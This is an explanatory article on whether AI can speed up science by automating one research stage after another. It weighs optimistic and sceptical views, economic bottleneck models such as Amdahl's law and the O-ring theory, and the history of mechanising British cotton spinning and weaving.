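# Can AI accelerate science by automating one research stage after another?

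## The claim that automating one stage of research unlocks the next

Research automation means using software and machines to do scientific work that people used to do. It predates current AI. Statistics programs replaced hand calculation decades ago, and automatic weather stations collect readings without an observer. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and have widened the range of tasks that can be automated. AI systems now search the literature, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and, in some laboratories, control robots.

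Some people who build or study AI systems for research expect a cascade, in which automating one stage of research causes or enables the automation of the next, until the whole process runs many times faster. Others expect the gains to stop at the first stage that AI cannot automate.

### One project in seven stages

Gary Peltz, at Stanford University, wanted to find existing drugs that would treat liver fibrosis, the scarring behind about 1.4 million deaths from cirrhosis a year. Google DeepMind's 2026 essay on AI in science, *Conjecture Machines*, describes his search, in which the seven stages of research are easy to identify.

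The *question* was which existing drug might stop the scarring. At the *hypothesis or candidate* stage, Peltz chose two drugs from his own reading and experience. Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's LLM-based system for generating and ranking hypotheses, chose three. *Test design* meant deciding how to tell a useful drug from a useless one, using live human liver cells. The *experiment* tested the drugs on those cells. The *analysis* compared the drugs and found that neither of Peltz's two helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the fibrosis and promoted liver cell regeneration. *Verification* is checking whether a result is correct, by experiment, replication, formal proof or expert review. For a drug that works on cells, it means repeat experiments and eventually trials in patients. *Use* begins when doctors can prescribe the drug for its new purpose.

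Two successes out of three against none out of two is a small sample, and the result comes from the company that makes the tool. If the result holds up, Co-Scientist improved one stage, the choice of candidates. It didn't make the liver cells grow faster, and a trial still has to recruit patients and follow them, whoever proposed the drug. The trial is therefore probably the bottleneck, the stage whose speed or capacity limits the pace of the whole process.

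The division into seven stages is only a convenience. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, divides the same work into eight steps, beginning with a synthesis of the literature, and points out that real projects loop back because a failed experiment may expose a bad design or call for a new hypothesis. Many writers, including Google DeepMind, use "validation" to mean experiment and verification together.

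### The argument and the premise that carries it

The cascade argument runs as follows.

1. Research passes through stages, and the bottleneck among them sets the pace of the whole.
2. AI can automate at least one stage, so that it runs much faster or more cheaply than before.
3. Automating a stage makes it possible, or worthwhile, to automate the next, and this holds at every step along the chain. (This premise carries the weight.)
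4. The automated stages turn out work that the later stages can rely on.
5. Automation therefore spreads along the chain until the whole process runs far faster.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI has sped up some stages, but premise 3 is contested because it has to hold at every transition between stages. Seven stages have six transitions. If automation had an independent 80% chance of making each one, it would make all six only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is invented, but it shows why one or two early successes are weak evidence for the whole chain. How much a remaining manual stage slows research depends on how much time it takes, a relationship that formal models make exact.

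Stages also differ in what makes them hard to automate. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, name four factors: whether good input data exist, how much computation the task demands, how complicated the hardware has to be, and how subjective the goal is. Neighbouring stages can be hard for different reasons. Proposing a drug mostly takes data and computation, while testing it requires people or robots to do physical work.

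Automation could cross a join by at least three routes. This division, with its labels, is this reference's own.

Automating one stage of research can unlock the next through demand, because unprocessed output piles up and makes automating the next stage more valuable. Google DeepMind attributes its investment in automated laboratories, and that of companies such as Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences, to the growing stock of untested ideas.

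Automating one stage of research can unlock the next by producing data or tools that make it technically possible to automate. Musslick and colleagues describe how this happened in behavioural science, where online experiments automated data collection and yielded datasets large enough for machine learning to search for models of behaviour.

In *unlocking by transfer*, the same general ability that automated one stage also automates the next. For example, an LLM that can write software can write the script that cleans and merges a laboratory's datasets.

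Each route has an obvious weakness. A backlog attracts investment only if people think it contains something worthwhile. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that scientists are unlikely to pay for tests of AI-generated hypotheses without sufficient reason to expect a finding, so even a million easily generated hypotheses may create very little demand for testing. Supply helps when the obstacle was missing data, but much less when the next stage needs a robot that doesn't exist yet. Custom laboratory hardware often costs millions of dollars, and Musslick and colleagues note that little of it carries over from one field to another. Transfer is the most powerful of the three routes for work at a computer, because one improvement in the underlying model can help automate several stages at once. The invented odds above assume independence, so they would be too pessimistic for that work.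 At the laboratory bench, transfer needs equipment that software can control.

None of the routes does much about subjective goals, and those matter most at the very start, in choosing the question.

### The optimistic view

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, pictures knowledge as a tree in which solving certain problems, the "root nodes", opens up whole new branches of research. His chief example in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, is protein folding, the problem that DeepMind's AlphaFold system addressed. Kohli (2026), who set up the company's science programme, defines root node problems in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* as foundational bottlenecks whose solution would "unlock cascades of transformative, downstream discovery". He also wants them to be problems that scientists broadly agree traditional methods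 will not solve within a decade.

This claim is about discoveries. A solved root node gives researchers more to work on, but machines may not be able to do that work. The tests that Hassabis applies before taking on a problem suggest caution. He looks for three things: a huge space of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein folding met all three tests, with about 150,000 known structures to learn from. The stage that follows a solved root node has to meet them too, and a trial in patients does not, because researchers have to wait for the outcome. Hassabis also calls asking the right question the hardest part of science and thinks current systems lack that kind of creativity.

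Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the fuller case in October 2024 in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He starts from an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and able to direct laboratory equipment or people. Then he asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task and what else would hold the work back. His list has five entries:

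- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments must follow one another;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists lack the accelerator results to choose between theories;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that even a very powerful AI could predict only marginally further ahead;
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
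- physical laws.

Amodei accepts that the sceptics' bottlenecks severely limit progress in the short run, but he argues that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", for instance by developing cell-based methods that replace animal experiments, or by improving the trial system. He regards only physical laws as absolute limits. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that does nearly the whole job, so his essay relies more on transfer than on either of the other routes.

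Amodei estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than lucky search. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about the natural CRISPR system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time, and Amodei guesses that this would make them at least ten times as frequent. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He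 thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, whereas the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked well, won approval in nine months.

He says himself that the numbers are guesses, and the history supports them less firmly than it seems to. The 25-year gap before someone saw the use of CRISPR could reflect a shortage of clever people, but it could also reflect a shortage of the surrounding knowledge that made the use visible. Some readers objected from the opposite side, including a commenter in the LessWrong thread on the essay who saw no reason to be confident that most of these bottlenecks resist every attempt to speed them up or avoid them.

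Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argues in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that AI ability is uneven, that a single weakness can hold back a whole task, and that AI companies therefore concentrate on fixing that weakness. He calls it a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes. Once it is fixed, he writes, "everything behind it comes flooding through". For example, LLMs could already read a book and summarise it, but the slide decks they made stayed dull until Google's image generator became good enough to draw each slide as a picture.

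The example is a special case. The flood came because every other stage in the chain already worked and needed only the images. In Peltz's project, by contrast, candidates come easily and the stages after them are slow. Mollick recognizes this too, writing that if AI multiplied good drug ideas by ten, the rate of approval would become the constraint, and the bottleneck would have moved "from intelligence to institutions".

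### The case against

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes an AI that is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer, and asks what would still limit science. He finds four things: selecting what deserves attention, access to the physical world, validating claims, and institutions with the authority to act on a result and answer for it. These become scarce as reasoning becomes abundant. Some people in the industry report early signs of this. Annalisa Pawlosky, of Google's Co-Scientist team, told R&D World that the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

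DeBardeleben raises a good objection to his own argument, which is that selection and validation are partly reasoning, so a capable AI should make them easier too. He replies that some inputs cannot come from inference. No model contains a measurement that nobody has made, and public authority has to come from an institution. This reply is convincing about measurement but weaker on selection. He cites a benchmark on which automatic ranking of hypotheses remained far from reliable, but it tested present systems, and he assumes much better ones.

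Physical limits slow experiments in biology. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty points out that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, and that human cells divide about once a day. Biologists also lack the data to predict reliably whether a given plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. McCarty calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since AI would speed up experiments but needs faster experiments to supply its data. He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have needed to notice an oily film in a dish without being told to look for it.

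Institutional waits also slow research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, counts 12 to 18 months from grant application to award, years to recruit some patient groups, and months for ethics approvals and data agreements. Blekhman's best example is the start-up Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules was AI drug design, and much of the gain in speed came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby.

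Blekhman takes this as proof that the speed did not come from AI. A defender of the cascade could answer that easier drug design unlocked the rest of the process by making it worth rebuilding. The example fits both readings, but putting veterinarians on standby reorganises human work, so it gives less support to the claim that the next stage can be *automated*.

The two camps disagree mostly about how fast the remaining bottlenecks will ease. Bottlenecks do ease. McCarty notes that the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, and that the marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 for *E. coli*. But the drop in DNA prices took about two decades, and prices have been flat or rising since 2020. Amodei's timetable requires changes of that size within a few years, at many stages at once.

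The answer will also vary by field, because errors take longer to discover in some fields than in others. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimate that a proof checker in mathematics takes seconds, a quantum-mechanical calculation for a new material takes hours, and an attempt to make the material takes months, after which someone still has to interpret the result. They do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics. In the natural-science successes they review, people still specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

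### Three questions that people run together

Automation can speed up one stage of research without speeding up the whole process, and it can speed up the whole process without making knowledge advance faster. Impressive speedups in a single stage are often mistaken for evidence of the other two.

Some striking evidence suggests that AI can speed up single stages of research. Mollick reports a study in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence, in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. A person still had to handle the exceptions, such as writing to authors for unpublished data.

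How much automating a stage speeds up the whole process depends on the share of time that stage used to take. Blekhman calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses make up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to measure, and claims about it are less precise. Kohli writes that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable materials, delivered the equivalent of eight hundred years of scientific progress on the day the company released its candidates. Kohli adds in the same essay that laboratories must still make and test the most promising ones, so the figure more fairly describes the supply of candidates than scientific progress.

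Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and co-workers' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times the citations. AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% shrinkage in the range of topics studied and a 22% drop in engagement between scientists. More papers on fewer topics is not the result optimists hope for, but scientists who take up AI may have been more productive to begin with, and a count of topics doesn't directly measure how much anyone learned about the ones that remain.

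## How much a research chain speeds up when some stages stay manual

Blekhman's estimate of how little a project gains from faster reading and hypotheses applies a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The time that goes to the parts nobody has sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. If a share p of a project's time goes to stages that AI makes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

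When the automated stages take no time at all, this becomes 1 / (1 − p).

### Ten stages of equal length

Take a project with ten stages of one month each, and suppose that an automated stage takes no time.

| Stages automated | Months left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |

Each automated stage saves one month, but each speeds up research more than the last, because a month is a tenth of the original project and half of a project with two months left. A laboratory that does one project at a time would finish 12 projects in ten years with no automation, 24 with five automated stages and 120 with nine. Most of the gain comes from the last few stages, so automating only half the stages delivers a small part of it.

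Optimists and sceptics should therefore also expect much the same early results. The first step would produce an 11% speed-up whether the cascade went on to succeed or stalled there permanently.

Real stages differ in length. If one stage takes half of a project's time, automating that stage alone doubles the speed, and so does automating all the others and leaving that one manual.

### Queues, and the odds of finishing the chain

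Amdahl's law describes one project moving through its stages in order. Most laboratories run many projects at once, so the capacity of each stage matters more than its duration.

Suppose a laboratory forms 100 hypotheses a month and can test 10. It gets 10 results a month, and after a year it has 1,080 untested hypotheses. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 1,000 a month, the laboratory still gets 10 results a month, and after a year it has 11,880 untested hypotheses.

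Automating an early stage can still speed up research by sending better work to a later bottleneck, even when sending more work would not help. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one hypothesis in 100 is right. If it picks at random, it finds a correct one every ten months on average. If AI ranks the hypotheses well enough that one in ten of those tested is right, the laboratory finds one a month on average without running more tests.

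If each of five stages independently has an 80% chance of being automated, the same invented figure as before, the chance of automating all five is 33% (0.8⁵). If a single advance in AI would automate three of them, the chance rises to 51% (0.8³), and if it would automate all five, to 80%.

The speed-up also depends on whether stages can be automated in any order. If they can, the most likely outcome, at 41%, is that four of the five get automated, which makes the process five times as fast. In a strict cascade, each stage can be automated only after the one before it, so automation stops at the first failure. The chance of automating exactly four stages then drops to 8%, and there is a 36% chance of automating one or none, which makes the process at most 1.25 times as fast. A field is therefore better off if automating its later stages doesn't depend on automating the earlier ones.

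Some evidence suggests that automated steps cluster together. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. They find that a step is more likely to be done by AI if a neighbouring step already is, and that jobs use AI less when their AI-suited steps are scattered among other work. This fits the cascade argument, but the evidence concerns jobs in general rather than research. Neighbouring steps are also often similar, so the same AI ability may suit both, without the automation of one having made it easier to automate the other.

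### What a research budget buys

Amdahl's law counts only time. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much progress a fixed budget buys, which turns Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" into something one can calculate. The core of his model is

Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

where the integral adds up all research tasks j, numbered from 0 to 1.

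- Z is the outcome that the research aims to improve, such as survival with a heart condition, and Ż is how fast it improves.
- ζ is a scaling constant. φ records whether progress gets harder (below 0) or easier (above 0) as Z rises.
- r(j) is the work completed on task j. For a machine task it equals the machine's productivity m(j) times the quantity of machines x(j). For a human task it equals people's productivity H times the quantity of labour l(j).
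- γ is the share of tasks that machines can perform, and M is their average productivity on those tasks.
- θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The lower it is, the more the worst-performed tasks hold back the rest.

The laboratory divides a budget D between machines, at price μ, and labour, at wage w, to maximise Ż.

Suppose two equally important inputs both start at 1, and one grows without limit while the other stays at 1. If θ = 1 (an ordinary average) or θ = 0, output also grows without limit. If θ = −1 (the harmonic mean), output never exceeds 2. This last case corresponds to Amdahl's law, and Jones uses it for most of his examples.

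He also assumes that a third of research spending initially goes to machines, because labour's share is about two thirds in American and OECD data. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

The 2.25 figure is the product of two equal gains. At θ = −1, tasks that take a third of the money also account for a third of the drag on progress, so removing that third multiplies progress by 1.5, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory also stops paying for those tasks and spends the money on people for the remaining work, which raises their output by a factor of 1.5 as well, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The second gain exists only where money can speed up the remaining work, for example by hiring more chemists. Money can't shorten a two-year follow-up of patients, so 1.5 is the better guide for waits like that.

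Much of the machinery counted here consists of telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, which smarter software doesn't replace. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast even if AI were infinitely good at them. That would still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that the same proportional increase in growth, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years.

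Larger numbers require machines to take over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines the ceiling on the speed-up is

[ρ × (1 − s)]^((1 − θ)/θ)

where s is the initial machine share of spending and ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still perform. At θ = −1 and s = ⅓, taking over 25% of human tasks gives at most 4 times the progress. Taking over 90% gives at most 225 times. Even the second figure assumes perfection at every machine task, instruments included. If machines begin with half of all tasks and become 100 times as productive instead of infinitely so, his full formula gives about 59.

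Machines cannot produce a tenfold acceleration, his threshold for "transformative" AI, until they take over about half of the human tasks, however capable they are. If they take over 60%, they need to be roughly 100 times as productive as now, and at 80% only about 10 times. The range of tasks they can do matters more than how well they do a few of them, which favours fields such as pure mathematics and software (unless computing power runs short) over drug development and particle physics.

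The model gives the value of a cascade at each point, and most of that value comes near the end. It doesn't produce a cascade itself, because γ and M change only when the modeller changes them. It also shows that if machines are only just cheap enough to be worth using, extending them to every remaining task doesn't change the rate of progress.

All of these figures depend on θ, and the evidence for θ is thin. Jones takes −1 from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But the inputs in that study were people, as Jones acknowledges in a footnote. How a weaker colleague affects a team may be a poor guide to how a slow animal study affects a project whose other stages run on AI.

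His other arguments are looser. One is that a single failed task ruins many projects, which implies a θ of zero or less. Another is that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. That is true, but economists never spent lifetimes inverting matrices, so the comparison overstates how much of the old bottleneck the computer removed. Particle physics may be a better example. According to Bronwyn Hall's discussion of the paper, computers transformed some of its central tasks, while people still perform a large share of the important ones.

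The ceiling depends heavily on θ, dropping from 225 to 58 if θ is −2 and rising to 3,375 if θ is −½. Jones suggests that designers of AI benchmarks could estimate θ directly by varying how well each task is done and measuring the final result. Until someone does this for a given field, his model is more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting.

### Stages that multiply

Quality matters as well as speed, because errors in one stage spoil the work after it. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a project has ten stages and researchers get each one right 90% of the time, the whole project comes out right 35% of the time, and perfecting one stage raises that only to 39%. The newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares such work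 to cooking, where following most of a recipe isn't good enough.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, apply multiplication to the stages of research. In their model a scientist's productivity is the product of four terms:

productivity = questions × ideas × designs × testing

Their example is a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a faulty protein. The first term is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period. The second measures how well the team combines existing ideas to decide what kind of molecule to look for. The third is the chance that a proposed molecule passes its test, and the fourth is the number of tests a scientist can run per period.

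While success is rare, this model allows much larger gains than Amdahl's law. If AI raises the chance that a molecule works from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the team needs ten tests on average instead of a hundred, so productivity rises tenfold even though testing is no faster. These gains are limited because a chance can't exceed 1. The idea stage acts as a simple multiplier only while success there is rare, and the chances at the question and design stages have the same upper limit. Once AI makes success at all three stages nearly certain, productivity can rise much further only if the team runs more tests. The model then behaves like the laboratory with 10 tests a month.

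Except in the extreme case, because the stages multiply, improving one raises the value of automating another proportionally. When one test in ten succeeds instead of one in a hundred, each test is worth ten times as much, so the team has ten times the incentive to pay for robots that run more of them. In the model, this doesn't make the robots easier to build. But Agrawal and colleagues expect better AI to improve robots somewhat, to the extent that robotics depends on software.

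They assume, rather than derive from their model, that human judgment will stay necessary in some stages for about the next ten years, especially where data are sparse. In one of their examples, people and an algorithm share a stage. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to know what about a defendant's face influences a judge's decision on pre-trial detention. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people then compared the pairs and named the differences, which were how well-groomed and how full-faced the defendant appeared. They also cite visual puzzles that people solve by guessing a rule from a few examples, but this evidence is weakening fast. They report that on the second version of the test, the best AI systems went from low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, close to the average person's 60%.

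When the quality of a project depends on the quality of each stage multiplied together, automating one stage can also weaken the case for automating the next. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker whose task is automated spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. Those tasks become more valuable, which is a reason to automate them, but the worker also does them better, which raises the standard a machine has to beat. For example, a biologist who no longer writes analysis code has more time for bench work, so a mediocre robot may look less attractive than before. In the same model, automation can come in jumps because some machines are worth adopting only together with others. Several tasks may then be automated at once after a period of no change, even though the technology improved smoothly.

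### When automation speeds up automation

The models so far take the machines' abilities as inputs. Automating one task may change whether automating another is worthwhile, but it doesn't improve the machines. A fuller test of the cascade argument needs a model in which it does.

Stanford economist Charles Jones, who has written about this with Christopher Tonetti, calls tasks that limit total output "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Charles Jones concludes that growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

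Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate this for the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at some task, firms automate it. Output rises, and part of it funds more research, which produces the next ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. It is a cascade in the full sense because each round of automation helps bring about the next.

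Before simulating the future, they estimate that machines performed about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms had kept adopting better machines but used them only for tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost. Automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain builds up afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the person doesn't. So automating a research stage may do little for the pace of research in the first few years, even if it matters a great deal later.

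The simulation has two settings. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth creeps up from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. ("Infinite" means that the equations break down. It is not a forecast.)

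These figures come from the 29 March 2026 version, which the authors mark as preliminary. In slides for a 1 May 2026 talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones already puts growth in 2040 at 13% for the faster setting.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether the last few tasks are automated. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks stay manual permanently, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the slower setting, however, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years. This is the ten-stage problem on the scale of an economy, and decades of data may not be enough to tell whether every task will eventually be automated.

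The pace is slow largely because Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are strongly complementary. Their assumption corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, which makes bottlenecks much stronger than in Benjamin Jones's model. Infinite productivity on 95% of tasks then raises output only 3.6 times, compared with 20 times if θ were −1. They base their choice on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which is quite different from how easily a good analysis makes up for a slow experiment.

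Their historical estimates are also less reliable than their precision suggests. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each sector and label which were automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported, the yearly advantage of machines over people in private business shrinks from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1. The model also treats research as spending out of general output, with no separate stages, so it can't show whether automated hypotheses lead to automated experiments.

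The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task is holding them up. Leaving out this unlocking by demand biases the simulation towards slower progress. The post adds that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Both criticisms seem right, though the post offers no alternative estimate and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

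*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) does include unlocking by supply, because automated tasks generate data that make further tasks possible to automate. Depending on the conditions, automation either stops partway or eventually reaches every task. Even if it reaches every task, it is slow in the long run, because the share left to people shrinks as a power of time. In the simplest version, each halving of that share takes twice as long as the one before. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 1.7% of the remaining manual tasks have historically been automated each year, a rate that halves the manual share roughly every 40 years. Growth in the data-driven model can still explode once investment responds, even if automation finishes slowly.

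### Replacing the slow stage with something else

Benjamin Jones's model and the flywheel simulation both start from a fixed set of tasks. Amodei would object that a task can become unnecessary without being automated. He hopes, for example, that cell-based methods will replace animal experiments.

Jones and Tonetti's answer is to define a task by what it achieves. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor steered by GPS. Only the procedure has changed, and in their equations a better procedure means higher productivity at the task. By the same logic, the task in Amodei's example is finding out whether a drug is toxic, and testing on cells is a faster procedure for it than testing on animals.

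Amdahl's law still works mathematically when a remaining stage gets faster, as long as the formula uses the new duration. In the ten-stage project with nine stages automated, suppose researchers replace the last one-month stage with a procedure that takes three days. The speed-up rises from 10 to about 100. The new procedure doesn't have to be automated, since a manual test that took three days would give the same speed-up.

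Jones and Tonetti's approach works less well as a forecast. It counts new procedures as productivity, so a forecast depends heavily on how fast they will arrive, and Jones and Tonetti take that rate from past data. People who expect AI to find shortcuts that no one found before dispute that rate, and data that end in 2023 can't settle the disagreement.

A shortcut also has to do the whole job of the stage it replaces. If the cell test takes a tenth of the time but misses half of the toxic drugs that the animal study would have caught, those drugs go on to fail in patient trials, which adds wasted work to the slowest stage.

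The list of tasks can also grow. Benjamin Jones notes that new tools may create new work for people, and that laboratories add checks where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a laboratory may need a new sorting stage when the number of molecules proposed each month rises from ten to ten thousand. Jones and Tonetti observe that when tasks are complementary, each additional necessary task is another possible weak link and can lower output. An estimate based on a fixed list of tasks therefore understates the speedup where researchers find shorter ways to get the same answer, and overstates it where the extra output needs new checks.

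## Cotton spinning and weaving as a cascade of machines

The best-known historical example of a cascade is the British cotton industry, which went from spinning wheels and hand looms to steam-powered mills between the 1730s and the 1850s. Making cloth has two main stages. Spinners draw out raw fibre and twist it into yarn, and weavers pass one set of threads, the weft, over and under another, the warp. Historians usually say that each new machine left some other stage unable to keep up, and that an inventor then mechanised that stage.

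John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. It carried the weft across the loom faster than a weaver could pass it by hand, so weavers used up yarn faster than spinners could make it. Three spinning machines followed: James Hargreaves's jenny in about 1764, Richard Arkwright's water frame in 1769 and Samuel Crompton's mule in 1779. Yarn became so plentiful that weavers couldn't keep up, and in 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom. The mills also needed more raw cotton. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 made it much cheaper to supply by pulling the fibre away from the seeds.

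Only the link from yarn to the power loom runs from an earlier stage to a later one. The shuttle sped up weaving, which put pressure on spinning, the stage before it, and faster spinning put pressure on cotton cleaning, which comes earlier still. A faster stage can therefore cause a shortage of materials from earlier stages as well as a backlog at later ones. In research, a laboratory that could test ten times as many drugs would have more reason to pay for good candidates.

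In 1760, English cotton machinery was still nearly as simple as India's, according to Edward Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835). The jenny's wheel turned a row of spindles instead of the spinning wheel's one, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out the fibre as the spinner's hand had done. The economic historian Robert Allen reports in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007) that the first jennies had 12 spindles, that 24 soon became standard, and that workshop models settled at about 80, still with one operator. Once the machines spread, the price of a pound of fine yarn, of the grade called 100-count, fell from 38 shillings in 1786 to 9½ shillings in 1800, according to *The Steam Revolution* (2021), a history blog post.

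### Sixty years from patent to takeover

Cheap yarn first created work for people. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017), Allen gives these figures for cotton weaving in Britain:

| Year | Cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
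| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Thirty-five years after Cartwright's patent, the number of hand weavers was still rising and was more than six times the 1780 figure. Power looms took 47 years to reach about half of cloth output and 60 to reach 95%. The weaver figures for 1780 and 1792 are weaker evidence than the rest because Allen calculated them by dividing the available yarn by an assumed output per weaver. They therefore can't independently show that more yarn drew in more weavers.

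Cartwright designed a mechanical loom but never made it profitable. His first one needed two men to run it. He spent about £30,000 on improvements, and his experiments ended after a 400-loom mill using his design burnt down. William Horrocks of Stockport started work on a mechanical loom in 1795 and in 1802 patented one that used a crank to drive its parts, where earlier designs had used cams. His loom was the first to move from development into commercial use.

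Horrocks's loom was slower than a good hand weaver. Allen estimates that the loom averaged 35 picks, or passes of the shuttle, a minute over the working day, allowing for stoppages, while the weaver averaged 65. The loom could compete because a factory ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, because its operators were women, who earned less than hand weavers, and because of a second invention.

Weavers had to keep stopping the loom to stiffen the warp with flour paste, a job called dressing. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, patented in 1803 and 1804, dressed the warp before it went on the loom. One weaver with an assistant could then mind two looms. So weaving could be mechanised profitably only after someone noticed that dressing, a smaller job within it, needed its own machine.

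A weaver tending two looms at 35 picks a minute each made 70 picks a minute, hardly more than the 65 of a good hand weaver. The large gains came later, as engineers kept improving looms that were already in use. Average speeds reached about 76 picks a minute with Richard Roberts's loom of 1822, 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860. A weaver tending two looms at the 1860 speed would make about six times as many picks a minute as a good hand weaver.

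### Imbalances as focusing devices

The desire for lower costs, which every manufacturer has, doesn't explain why inventors worked on one machine rather than another. Nathan Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argues that imbalances between connected processes direct inventors' attention, and he calls such pressures focusing devices. When one part of a system improves, the parts around it limit the benefit, and the people who run the system can see exactly which parts those are.

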